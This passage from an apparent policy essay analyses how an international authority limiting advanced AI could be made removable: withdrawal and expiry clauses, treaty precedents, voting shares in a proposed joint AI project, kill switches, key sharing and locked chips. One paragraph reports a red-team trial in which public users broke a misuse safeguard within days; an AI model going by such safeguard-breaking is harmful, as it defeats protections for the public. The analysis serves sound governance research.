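The state would therefore leave, but the authority would keep its power over the state's AI. This is close to the borderline case described earlier, in which a state may resign from a body that destroys any data centre above its limit. Article XV does almost nothing, then, to make the authority removable.

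Scher and colleagues could reply that states that never joined would face the same threat of force, so a state that leaves cannot expect a freedom that no other state has. This reply is consistent, and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will probably accept it. It also means that a state must obey the most important rule whether or not it consents, and that its consent only affects whether it has a say in the rules.

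Making a departing state surrender its equipment helps with a problem from an earlier section, that officials may mistake a state with a fair complaint for a defector. A state that has given up its large clusters is plainly not leaving to train a forbidden model. But a government in a hurry to race would ignore Article XV, keep its chips and break the agreement without notice. The United States has far more chips than any other country, so it would lose the most by leaving lawfully. A country with no large clusters would give up little by leaving, but it would also gain little.

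A milder rule could let former members keep their chips in monitored data centres and continue running existing AI. They would still have to accept inspectors, but they would lose only the ability to race. This would make it harder for other members to stop a country from leaving by threatening to cut off its ordinary AI services.

An agreement of unlimited duration can still end. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, however, the members outside the Council would have no lawful way to end the agreement unless it had an expiry date.

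### How earlier treaties ended

Finke compared earlier arms-control and environmental treaties to find out how an agreement to limit AI might end. None of them lists conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover states that want to leave before then.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave or end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until someone gave notice | 2 years, ending it for all | Japan ended it in 1936 |
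| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Ozone agreements (1985 and 1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
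| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, but not during a war | Nobody has left |

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows how an expiry date can end a treaty without either side withdrawing. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed no second extension, so it expired in 2026.

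### Sovereignty against accuracy

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four standards. An accurate condition relaxes the limit when the danger has actually fallen. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. Finke also considers how much sovereignty a condition leaves to members and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
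|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state's own extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

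He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and governments that afraid accepted inspections they might otherwise have refused. Less frightened governments would probably put sovereignty first.

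No condition in the table scores high on both accuracy and sovereignty. A panel of experts could track the danger better than a fixed date could, but a government would have to follow the panel's judgement even if it was more or less cautious than the panel, or worried more about unemployment than about AI escaping control. A right to withdraw lets each government judge for itself, but any of them could then leave while the danger is still high.

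Even a technical test can be wrong. Finke describes a trial of a safeguard against misuse in which testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the first trial had been the condition for lifting a ban, states would have lifted it too early. People would also try to manipulate the result. Companies might aim to pass the test without making their AI safer, and somebody who wanted to prolong a ban could cause AI accidents on purpose.

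### A five-year limit and four months' notice

Finke proposes imposing the limit now and settling the conditions for relaxing it later. He adapts this from the ozone agreements, in which governments first committed to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later. Because AI moves much faster, he would start the restrictions at once. They would last five years, while a new organisation drafted conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.

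The members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke mentions that if the founders thought unanimity unlikely, they could name a smaller group of members whose approval would be enough. He prefers to leave the decision with governments because an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that were too strict or too lax.

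Any member could also leave earlier, because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free to respond before that state catches up. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might hold members back for too long. Four months is fairly short compared with other agreements, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86. Finke adds that the calculation would change if construction became faster or if reliable monitoring gave members earlier warning.

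Finke's proposal has a short notice period so that members can stay ahead of an outsider, while Scher and colleagues' has a long one so that the other members can disarm the one that is leaving. Under Finke's plan, the departing state keeps its chips. If it already had 100,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations about five months after giving notice. The other members could not lawfully stop it and would probably give notice too.

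Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. His clause protects members from outsiders, so it would serve no purpose if outsiders posed no threat. But members might also want protection from the authority itself, and they would need it most when the authority controlled AI everywhere. Without a right to withdraw, they would have to wait for the agreement to expire.

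### Removal without a coalition

Dismissal and overthrow are difficult because the authority's opponents must coordinate. An expiry date shifts that problem to its supporters, who must organise to keep it. In the earlier example of eighty members, dismissal took a two-thirds vote, or 54 states, so the authority could survive by satisfying 27. If it instead expires unless two-thirds vote to renew it, it must satisfy 54, and 27 unhappy states can end it.

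The change also makes it harder for an authority to isolate one group by favouring another. In the game with two blocs, an authority could safely abuse bloc A by sharing some of the proceeds with bloc B. If renewal needs both blocs' consent, A can end the authority by refusing, even if B stays loyal.

However, an expiry date ends an authority whether it is good or bad. It releases states that want to race along with states that have suffered abuse, and a state that plans to defect may only need to wait.

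### Intelsat's temporary agreement

Founders can also set a date for replacing an authority instead of ending it. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as a model for an AI project, began this way in 1964. Under its interim agreement, the United States had about 60 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites.

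According to Forethought, other countries accepted this in return for a promise to renegotiate. The Americans wanted a quick agreement and control over early decisions, especially the choice of satellite type. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position, so the American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

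The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Governments were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970, but the interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so deadlock prolonged American control.

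The conference opened in February 1969. Governments agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, ended COMSAT's management after a transition, and made it easier for countries to set up regional satellite systems.

A dominant state thus gave up its majority on the basis of a promise it had made nine years earlier. But it had never had much power to refuse, since a global satellite network was of little use unless other countries built ground stations or let others build them. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make such a bargain over AI if it expects its lead to grow. A growing lead would also weaken the other states' position by the second negotiation, so the promise would be worth less to them.

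### A deadline that depends on AGI

The draft treaty that MacAskill wrote for Forethought is also an interim arrangement. Its members must make a permanent settlement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, so they would have only two years if AGI arrived in 2043. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived, which could determine when the five years began.

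Five years could be far too long. In the earlier example, an AI project began with a strength of 20, against 100 for the nine states together, and doubled every year. After five years its strength would be 640. The states would then be negotiating with a body that could defeat all of them, unless they had kept control of its board or shared in its growth. If members want to bargain while they still have some power, they should set the deadline before AGI arrives or very soon afterwards.

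MacAskill's draft does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep 52 per cent of the votes, so it would gain from deadlock. It could also cause the deadlock, since amendments need two-thirds of the votes. If the treaty lapsed, members would have to decide who owned the project's models and data centres. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, so the United States might benefit from a lapse too. An authority that only forbids AI would leave far fewer assets to divide.

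### Preparing for the last day

States that expect a limit to end may prepare, while it is still in force, to race once it ends. Finke raises this problem himself and suggests that members might have to widen the restrictions to cover these preparations, which would make the restrictions harder to enforce.

The Washington treaty's limits on battleships were to stay in force until 31 December 1936, and then until two years after any one power gave notice (UK Treaty Series, 1924). Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. In its *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), the US State Department accepted that any nation had the right not to renew, and pointed out that the limits still applied for two years, during which governments could negotiate.

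Governments spent those years designing ships as well as negotiating. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the 1930 agreement in which the powers gave up their right to start replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. Britain chose the guns for its next class in 1935 and ordered one of the ships in July 1936. On 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty expired, British shipyards laid down two battleships. Japanese designers drew up 24 preliminary plans for the *Yamato* between 1934 and 1936, and workers began building it in secret in November 1937. Its planned displacement was 64,000 tons, against a treaty limit of 35,000.

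Britain still wanted limits. It had signed a new treaty with the United States and France in March 1936, and it chose smaller guns to fit the terms it hoped Japan would accept. But it prepared to build because it could not count on Japan's restraint. When a treaty expires, a race may therefore start even among states that would have preferred to renew it.

Battleships took years to finish, which gave rivals time to respond. The first of the British pair entered service in October 1940. A state that had 100,000 H100s ready could finish an AI training run of 10²⁶ operations 29 days after the limit ended. If the agreement restricted only training, as Finke assumes, the state could build the data centre beforehand. The Colossus 2 site took about 15½ months to approach a gigawatt, so a state building at that speed would have to start with about a quarter of the five-year term left to be ready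 at expiry. Once it had paid for the site, it would have a strong reason to oppose renewal.

Founders could reduce the reward for being ready first by raising the limit in steps. Finke expects gradual increases once members have met the agreed conditions, and the limit could rise the same way at expiry. If it rose tenfold a year from 10²⁴ operations, the first newly permitted runs would still be smaller than many that companies have already completed. But each step would have to be safe, and a timetable cannot guarantee that.

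### An authority that refuses to end

An authority with its own army might ignore its expiry date, even if its officials were not greedy for power. Officials who feared superintelligence would know that some states were waiting to race, and might conclude that leaving office would be irresponsible.

An expiry date does little good if the authority can choose or intimidate the people who vote on renewal. The law of March 1933 that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the parliament contained only his supporters, and it renewed the law.

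Neither Intelsat nor the Washington treaty is a good test of this danger, because Intelsat could not coerce its members and the Washington treaty created no permanent body that could have refused to disband.

An expiry date helps states act together because it makes a breach easy to recognise. States may disagree for years about whether a training limit is outdated, but they can all see that an authority is still giving orders the day after its mandate ended. In the game with two blocs, this would make each bloc think the other more likely to resist. It would not reduce what each bloc would lose by resisting, so it would not help against an authority too strong for both of them together.

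Founders can make an expiry date more reliable by arranging for members' support to end that day. Contributed troops would go home, payments would stop, and the national laws that allowed embargoes on the authority's behalf would lapse. To survive, the authority would then have to persuade its members to renew their support. These arrangements would work well if the authority depended on its members for force, but poorly if it had its own soldiers, weapons factories and advanced AI.

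### Who gains from deadlock

If members fail to agree by the expiry date, the default determines the outcome. The table shows four possible rules for an authority with eighty members, each with one vote.

| Rule | States needed to keep it | States needed to end it | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends unless all renew it | 80 | 1 | Any state that wants to race or be free of it |
| Ends unless two-thirds renew it | 54 | 27 | States that want to race, and those it has mistreated |
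| Continues unless two-thirds vote to end it | 27 | 54 | The authority and the members it favours |
| Continues until two-thirds approve a replacement | 27 | 54 | Members that do well under the present terms |

Unanimous renewal is too fragile for a large authority. If each of the eighty states were independently 99 per cent likely to agree, the chance of all eighty agreeing would be only 45 per cent. A single state could also demand favours for its vote. Finke's plan has this weakness unless the founders name a smaller group to decide. A council of two, like the one in the MIRI draft, would reach unanimity more easily, but an expiry date would then give the other 78 members no power.

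Deadlock under the last two rules could also leave the authority in place with a limit that controls AI development less and less. If nobody could change a limit of 10²⁴ operations for four years, and the operations needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, states could lawfully train models at the end of that period that would have taken about 80 times as many operations at the start.

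Members can also vote to give up their future chances to refuse renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Founders who wanted to keep expiry as a safeguard would have to cap the length of each renewal and make that cap hard to amend.

Term length involves another trade-off, because longer terms make a limit more likely to last but can leave members waiting longer to end an abusive authority. Suppose the world needs a limit for thirty years and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success. With five-year terms, the limit must be renewed five times and has a 59 per cent chance of lasting. With twenty-year terms, it must be renewed only once, and the chance is 90 per cent. But if the authority became abusive at a random point in a term, its members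 would wait an average of two and a half years for a five-year term to end, and ten years for a twenty-year term.

Founders could avoid part of this trade-off by setting different rules for ending the authority and ending the ban on dangerous training. The authority's mandate might lapse every five years unless two-thirds of members renewed it, while the ban continued until two-thirds voted to lift it. If members deadlocked, the authority would lose its powers but racing would still be illegal. That outcome would satisfy neither the states that wanted to race nor those that wanted to keep the authority as it was, so both would have some reason to negotiate a replacement. Until they agreed on one, members would have to enforce the ban themselves, which would be a weak arrangement against the strongest states.

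## Dividing facilities, shut-off switches and votes among members

An expiry date doesn't help members until the term ends. Founders could give members a more immediate check by dividing control of the authority's facilities so that nobody, including its own officials, could operate them alone. They could spread the facilities over several countries, give members shut-off switches, or require several governments to approve each use. American officials worked out the first approach in 1946 for atomic energy.

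### Atomic plants in many countries

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in his department, to study international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants drafted the plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. David Lilienthal, who ran a large government power company, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was a member.

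The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. If only the authority could mine uranium, inspectors could treat any other uranium mine as a violation without having to guess at its owner's motives.

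The authority's plants would have to be located in some country, and that country could send in soldiers. The consultants did not expect the authority to win such a fight, and thought a UN guard could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on a plan, written into the authority's charter, to spread similar plants and stockpiles across several countries. If one host seized the plants on its soil, the others could take over those on theirs and would be at no disadvantage. The same arrangement would protect them if the authority or the UN collapsed.

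A seizure would also have given warning. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the consultants estimated a state would need about a year after seizing a plant to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. They wanted to lengthen this delay by keeping stockpiles small and storing material in forms unsuitable for weapons.

States could easily have removed this authority. Any host country could have ended its control locally, and several acting together could have ended it entirely. But a country that wanted to break the agreement could have done the same. Its main penalty would have been that other countries could arm too. Fred Iklé thought this kind of response, which only restores the balance, was a poor deterrent.

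Data centres spread out in the same way would give even less protection. A country that seized a working data centre could start training almost at once, without the further step of making bombs that followed the seizure of an atomic plant. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also point out that additional nuclear weapons add little to a country's strategic position once it can retaliate after any attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. A country with one atomic plant might therefore deter a country with three, but a country with one data centre might never catch up with one that had three.

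### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought the consultants' design would do little more than give warning, possibly as little as three months. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to block them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission on 14 June 1946.

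The UN Security Council then had eleven members. It needed seven votes to act, including those of all five permanent members. Without the veto, any seven votes would presumably have been enough, so blocking a punishment would have taken five members instead of one permanent member. The Soviet Union could count on only one other member, Poland.

The United States was asking the Soviet Union to give up a protection that the United States had wanted for itself. According to Wu, American officials had supported the veto when they negotiated the UN Charter because their government would not let others order its forces into an unknown war. Baruch replied that his exception to the veto covered only atomic energy and that states would accept it freely.

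Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable at the time. The objection was sound because, even if a new voting rule made it lawful to punish a great power, other states would still have to fight that power with their own forces.

The Americans also suggested that the treaty might count some preparations for an atomic attack as an "armed attack", which would give other states a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues rely on the same article for their Protective Actions.

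### Who would disarm first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and only then considering how to enforce the ban, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history. This would have disarmed the United States with no assurance that other countries would comply. The Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs, which would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while its rival was still armed.

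*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had reassured Americans that the United States would still have atomic plants at every stage of the transition, and so would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down halfway. But the authority would begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. This schedule gave the Soviets a good reason to refuse the plan.

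American negotiators never said exactly at which stage they would destroy their bombs. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and depended on the bomb to balance Soviet troops. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm. Wu thinks the negotiators may also have missed an opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union offered to let the control body make some decisions by majority vote. They could have asked which decisions, and moved the argument away from the veto.

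Better bargaining would probably not have been enough. The Commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the talks stopped that November. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

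For that reason, the failure is weak evidence against spreading facilities, which the two sides hardly debated on its own merits. It is better evidence that a great power is unlikely to accept a voting rule under which its rivals can always outvote it.

### Votes in a joint AI project

In January 2026, MacAskill designed a joint AI project for Forethought, which could end up as a world government. The project addresses this difficulty by giving its strongest member more than half of the votes. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight together 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would share 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

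Members vote in proportion to their equity. Most decisions require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its goals, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The table assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares and that all equity carries votes.

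| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The United States, four other founders and all later investors | 82.5% | 5 | Passes | Fails |

The United States can block any major decision, because everyone else together falls well short of the two-thirds needed. Any four founders can also block one, since only five would be left in favour, and four of the smaller founders could do so with just 7.5 per cent of the equity between them. Later investors and the countries with reserved shares could not stop the founders even if they all voted together, because their combined 33 per cent is slightly too little.

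MacAskill's draft treaty adds amendments and enforcement to the list of major decisions, but it mentions only the two-thirds of votes and leaves out the founders' rule. Without that rule, the United States could end up able to rewrite the treaty by itself, because companies may buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other 77 points counted, the American share of the vote would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed. MacAskill clearly intends the United States to have 52 per cent of the votes, so a final text would have to set its voting share at 52 per cent and restore the founders' rule.

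Even with both corrections, no coalition could dismiss the project's leaders or change its terms if the United States objected. The same thresholds weaken enforcement, because the United States could veto any action against itself and any four founders could protect a defector.

### Switches and a divided key

The votes constrain the United States only as long as it obeys them, so MacAskill adds physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI.

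Dividing the facilities among members would do little by itself. Each of the other founders would host about 6 per cent of the computing power on average, an eighth of the American share, so they could match the United States only by acting together. The kill switches would have much more effect, since New Zealand could halt the project if each leader could use them alone. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this and mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. An unhappy founder could then withdraw its own contribution without disabling the others'.

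The trained model needs separate protection, since a thief could copy it and run it elsewhere. MacAskill would encrypt it and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine must cooperate to unlock it. Cryptographers have a standard method for this, called Shamir's secret sharing. In a small example with a key that any two holders can recover, the key is the number 7. Take a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

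y = 7 + 3x,

and give each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone could lie on a line through any key at all. To require six holders, the founders would use a fifth-degree curve, which takes six points to determine. Practical versions use a form of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key.

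The mathematics is reliable, but it protects only a stored model. A data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, so a country that took over the building while the model was running might get a working copy. The founders' refusal to unlock the model would then be too late to keep that country from using it.

### Chips that need continuing approval

An authority that only forbids advanced AI could share control of chips in similar ways. Scher and colleagues treat three such measures as optional additions to their agreement: mutual kill switches, chips that need continuing approval from several parties, and AI infrastructure in third countries.

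Mutual kill switches would help with the hardest case in the plan, a defection by the United States or China. Either country could turn off the other's data centres without firing a missile. The threat to stop a defector would be more credible because a switch would be less dangerous to use than bombs. But a switch would also be more tempting to use in other conflicts, such as a trade dispute. If one country shut down the other's AI services, the other would probably respond in kind.

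A kill switch works only if somebody sends it a signal, which a defector may be able to block. Under continuing approval, a chip runs only while it has a current licence, so blocking the licensing signal eventually stops the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such offline licensing among the tools of their "Compute Pause Button", along with hardware that shuts down any cluster above a set size. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those requiring changes to chips, are not ready to use.

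If data centres were placed in a third country, neither great power could seize them without crossing a border, which everyone would notice. The host could still seize them, or give in to pressure from a stronger neighbour. Each power would also rely on foreign territory for services that its hospitals and banks use every day, so this measure seems better suited to a few large training sites than to all AI.

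### Nine holders of one switch

Founders who create a shared shut-off switch must decide how many holders have to agree before it works. Suppose nine states share a switch that disables the authority's means of enforcement. If one state can use it alone, removal is easy, but a single defector can turn enforcement off when it begins to race. If seven must agree, a defector needs six other states to join it, but any three states can keep the authority running, however badly it treats the other six.

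If s of the nine states must agree to disable enforcement, then s defectors can disable it, and 10 − s loyal states can protect an abusive authority by refusing to agree. Raising one of these numbers lowers the other.

Invented probabilities can illustrate where the balance might lie. Suppose that in any year each state has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to disable enforcement for a bad reason, such as to race. If the authority becomes abusive, each state has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to stop it, since a few will profit from the abuse or fear a race more than the abuse. If the states decide independently, the chances are as follows.

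| States that must agree | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 90% |
| 7 | Less than 0.001% | 46% |

Requiring seven states for a shutdown instead of five barely improves enforcement, and it halves the chance of removing an abusive authority. The choice between four and five is closer. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is about 22 per cent if four states are enough and under 3 per cent if it takes five. People who think a single defection could kill everybody will want at least five, while those more afraid of permanent misrule might accept four.

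### Separate numbers for acting and stopping

Founders can use different numbers for different purposes. The trade-off in the example is sharp because disabling the authority also frees everyone to race. If large chips stay locked after the authority stops working, a defector gains much less by switching it off.

The nine states could arrange this by holding the approvals themselves. Chips would run a training job above the limit only with valid approvals from a set number of states, whether or not the authority still existed. The founders could then choose a different number for each decision, for instance:

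| Decision | States that must agree | States that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a training run above the limit | 8 | 2 |
| Cut off a state's ordinary AI services | 7 | 3 |
| Dismiss the authority | 5 | 5 |
| Suspend its power to give orders for a month | 4 | 6 |

Under these rules, five states could dismiss an abusive authority, but it would take eight to unlock their chips for a race. Four could stop the authority from giving orders for a month while they investigated a complaint. The chips would have to stay locked during that month, because a large data centre could otherwise finish a forbidden training run before the suspension ended. Founders would also have to forbid four states from renewing the suspension indefinitely, because that would in effect let four states dismiss the authority instead of five.

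The high number of votes needed to cut off ordinary services protects members that vote against the authority. A state with two allies among the other eight members could keep its existing AI running. But this rule works only if chips running a model can be distinguished from chips training one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to do this at first, through continuing physical access to the chips, while engineers develop mechanisms that owners cannot tamper with.

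Locks that outlast the authority could become hard to remove. If eight approvals were needed, any two states could keep the limit in place forever, even after all the others concluded that AI was safe. If six were needed, four states could prevent a race and a large majority could still lift the limit, but six states could also race over the objections of the other three.

### Collusion, seizure and replaced hardware

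States rarely decide independently. Suppose that three of the nine always act together and that the other probabilities stay the same. If five must agree, this alliance raises the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown from 0.09 per cent to about 1.1 per cent and lowers the chance that a justified one succeeds from 90 to 82 per cent.

Five of MacAskill's nine founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. If they persuaded one more founder, they would have the six needed to unlock the model. An authority's founders could require approval from several rival blocs, but each bloc would then have a veto, including over enforcement against its own members.

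Whatever the voting rules, the host country also has an advantage because its soldiers can reach the building first. If the switch only turns the machines off, the host may be able to turn them on again. If the switch destroys the machines, the members who hold it will hesitate to use it on uncertain evidence, since one mistake at a large site could cost billions of dollars. A compromise would be a lock that takes months to undo, so that a false alarm is costly but reversible.

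A host with enough time and skill could probably replace the locked parts or buy chips that never had locks. Most chips now in use were not built for shared control. Scher and colleagues warn that if nobody knew where the chips were, their owners could probably get around remote checks, for example by not updating the software. Shared switches therefore cannot replace searching for hidden chips or inspecting known ones.

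The switches could still lengthen breakout time. If replacing the locks took six months, the other members would have six months after a seizure to cut off supplies, restart their own programmes or threaten force. The consultants of 1946 counted on a similar delay. The delay would be shortest for a state able to design and make its own chips, which could prepare unlocked ones in advance. The United States and China come closest to having that ability, so shared switches would be least dependable against the two states most likely to race.
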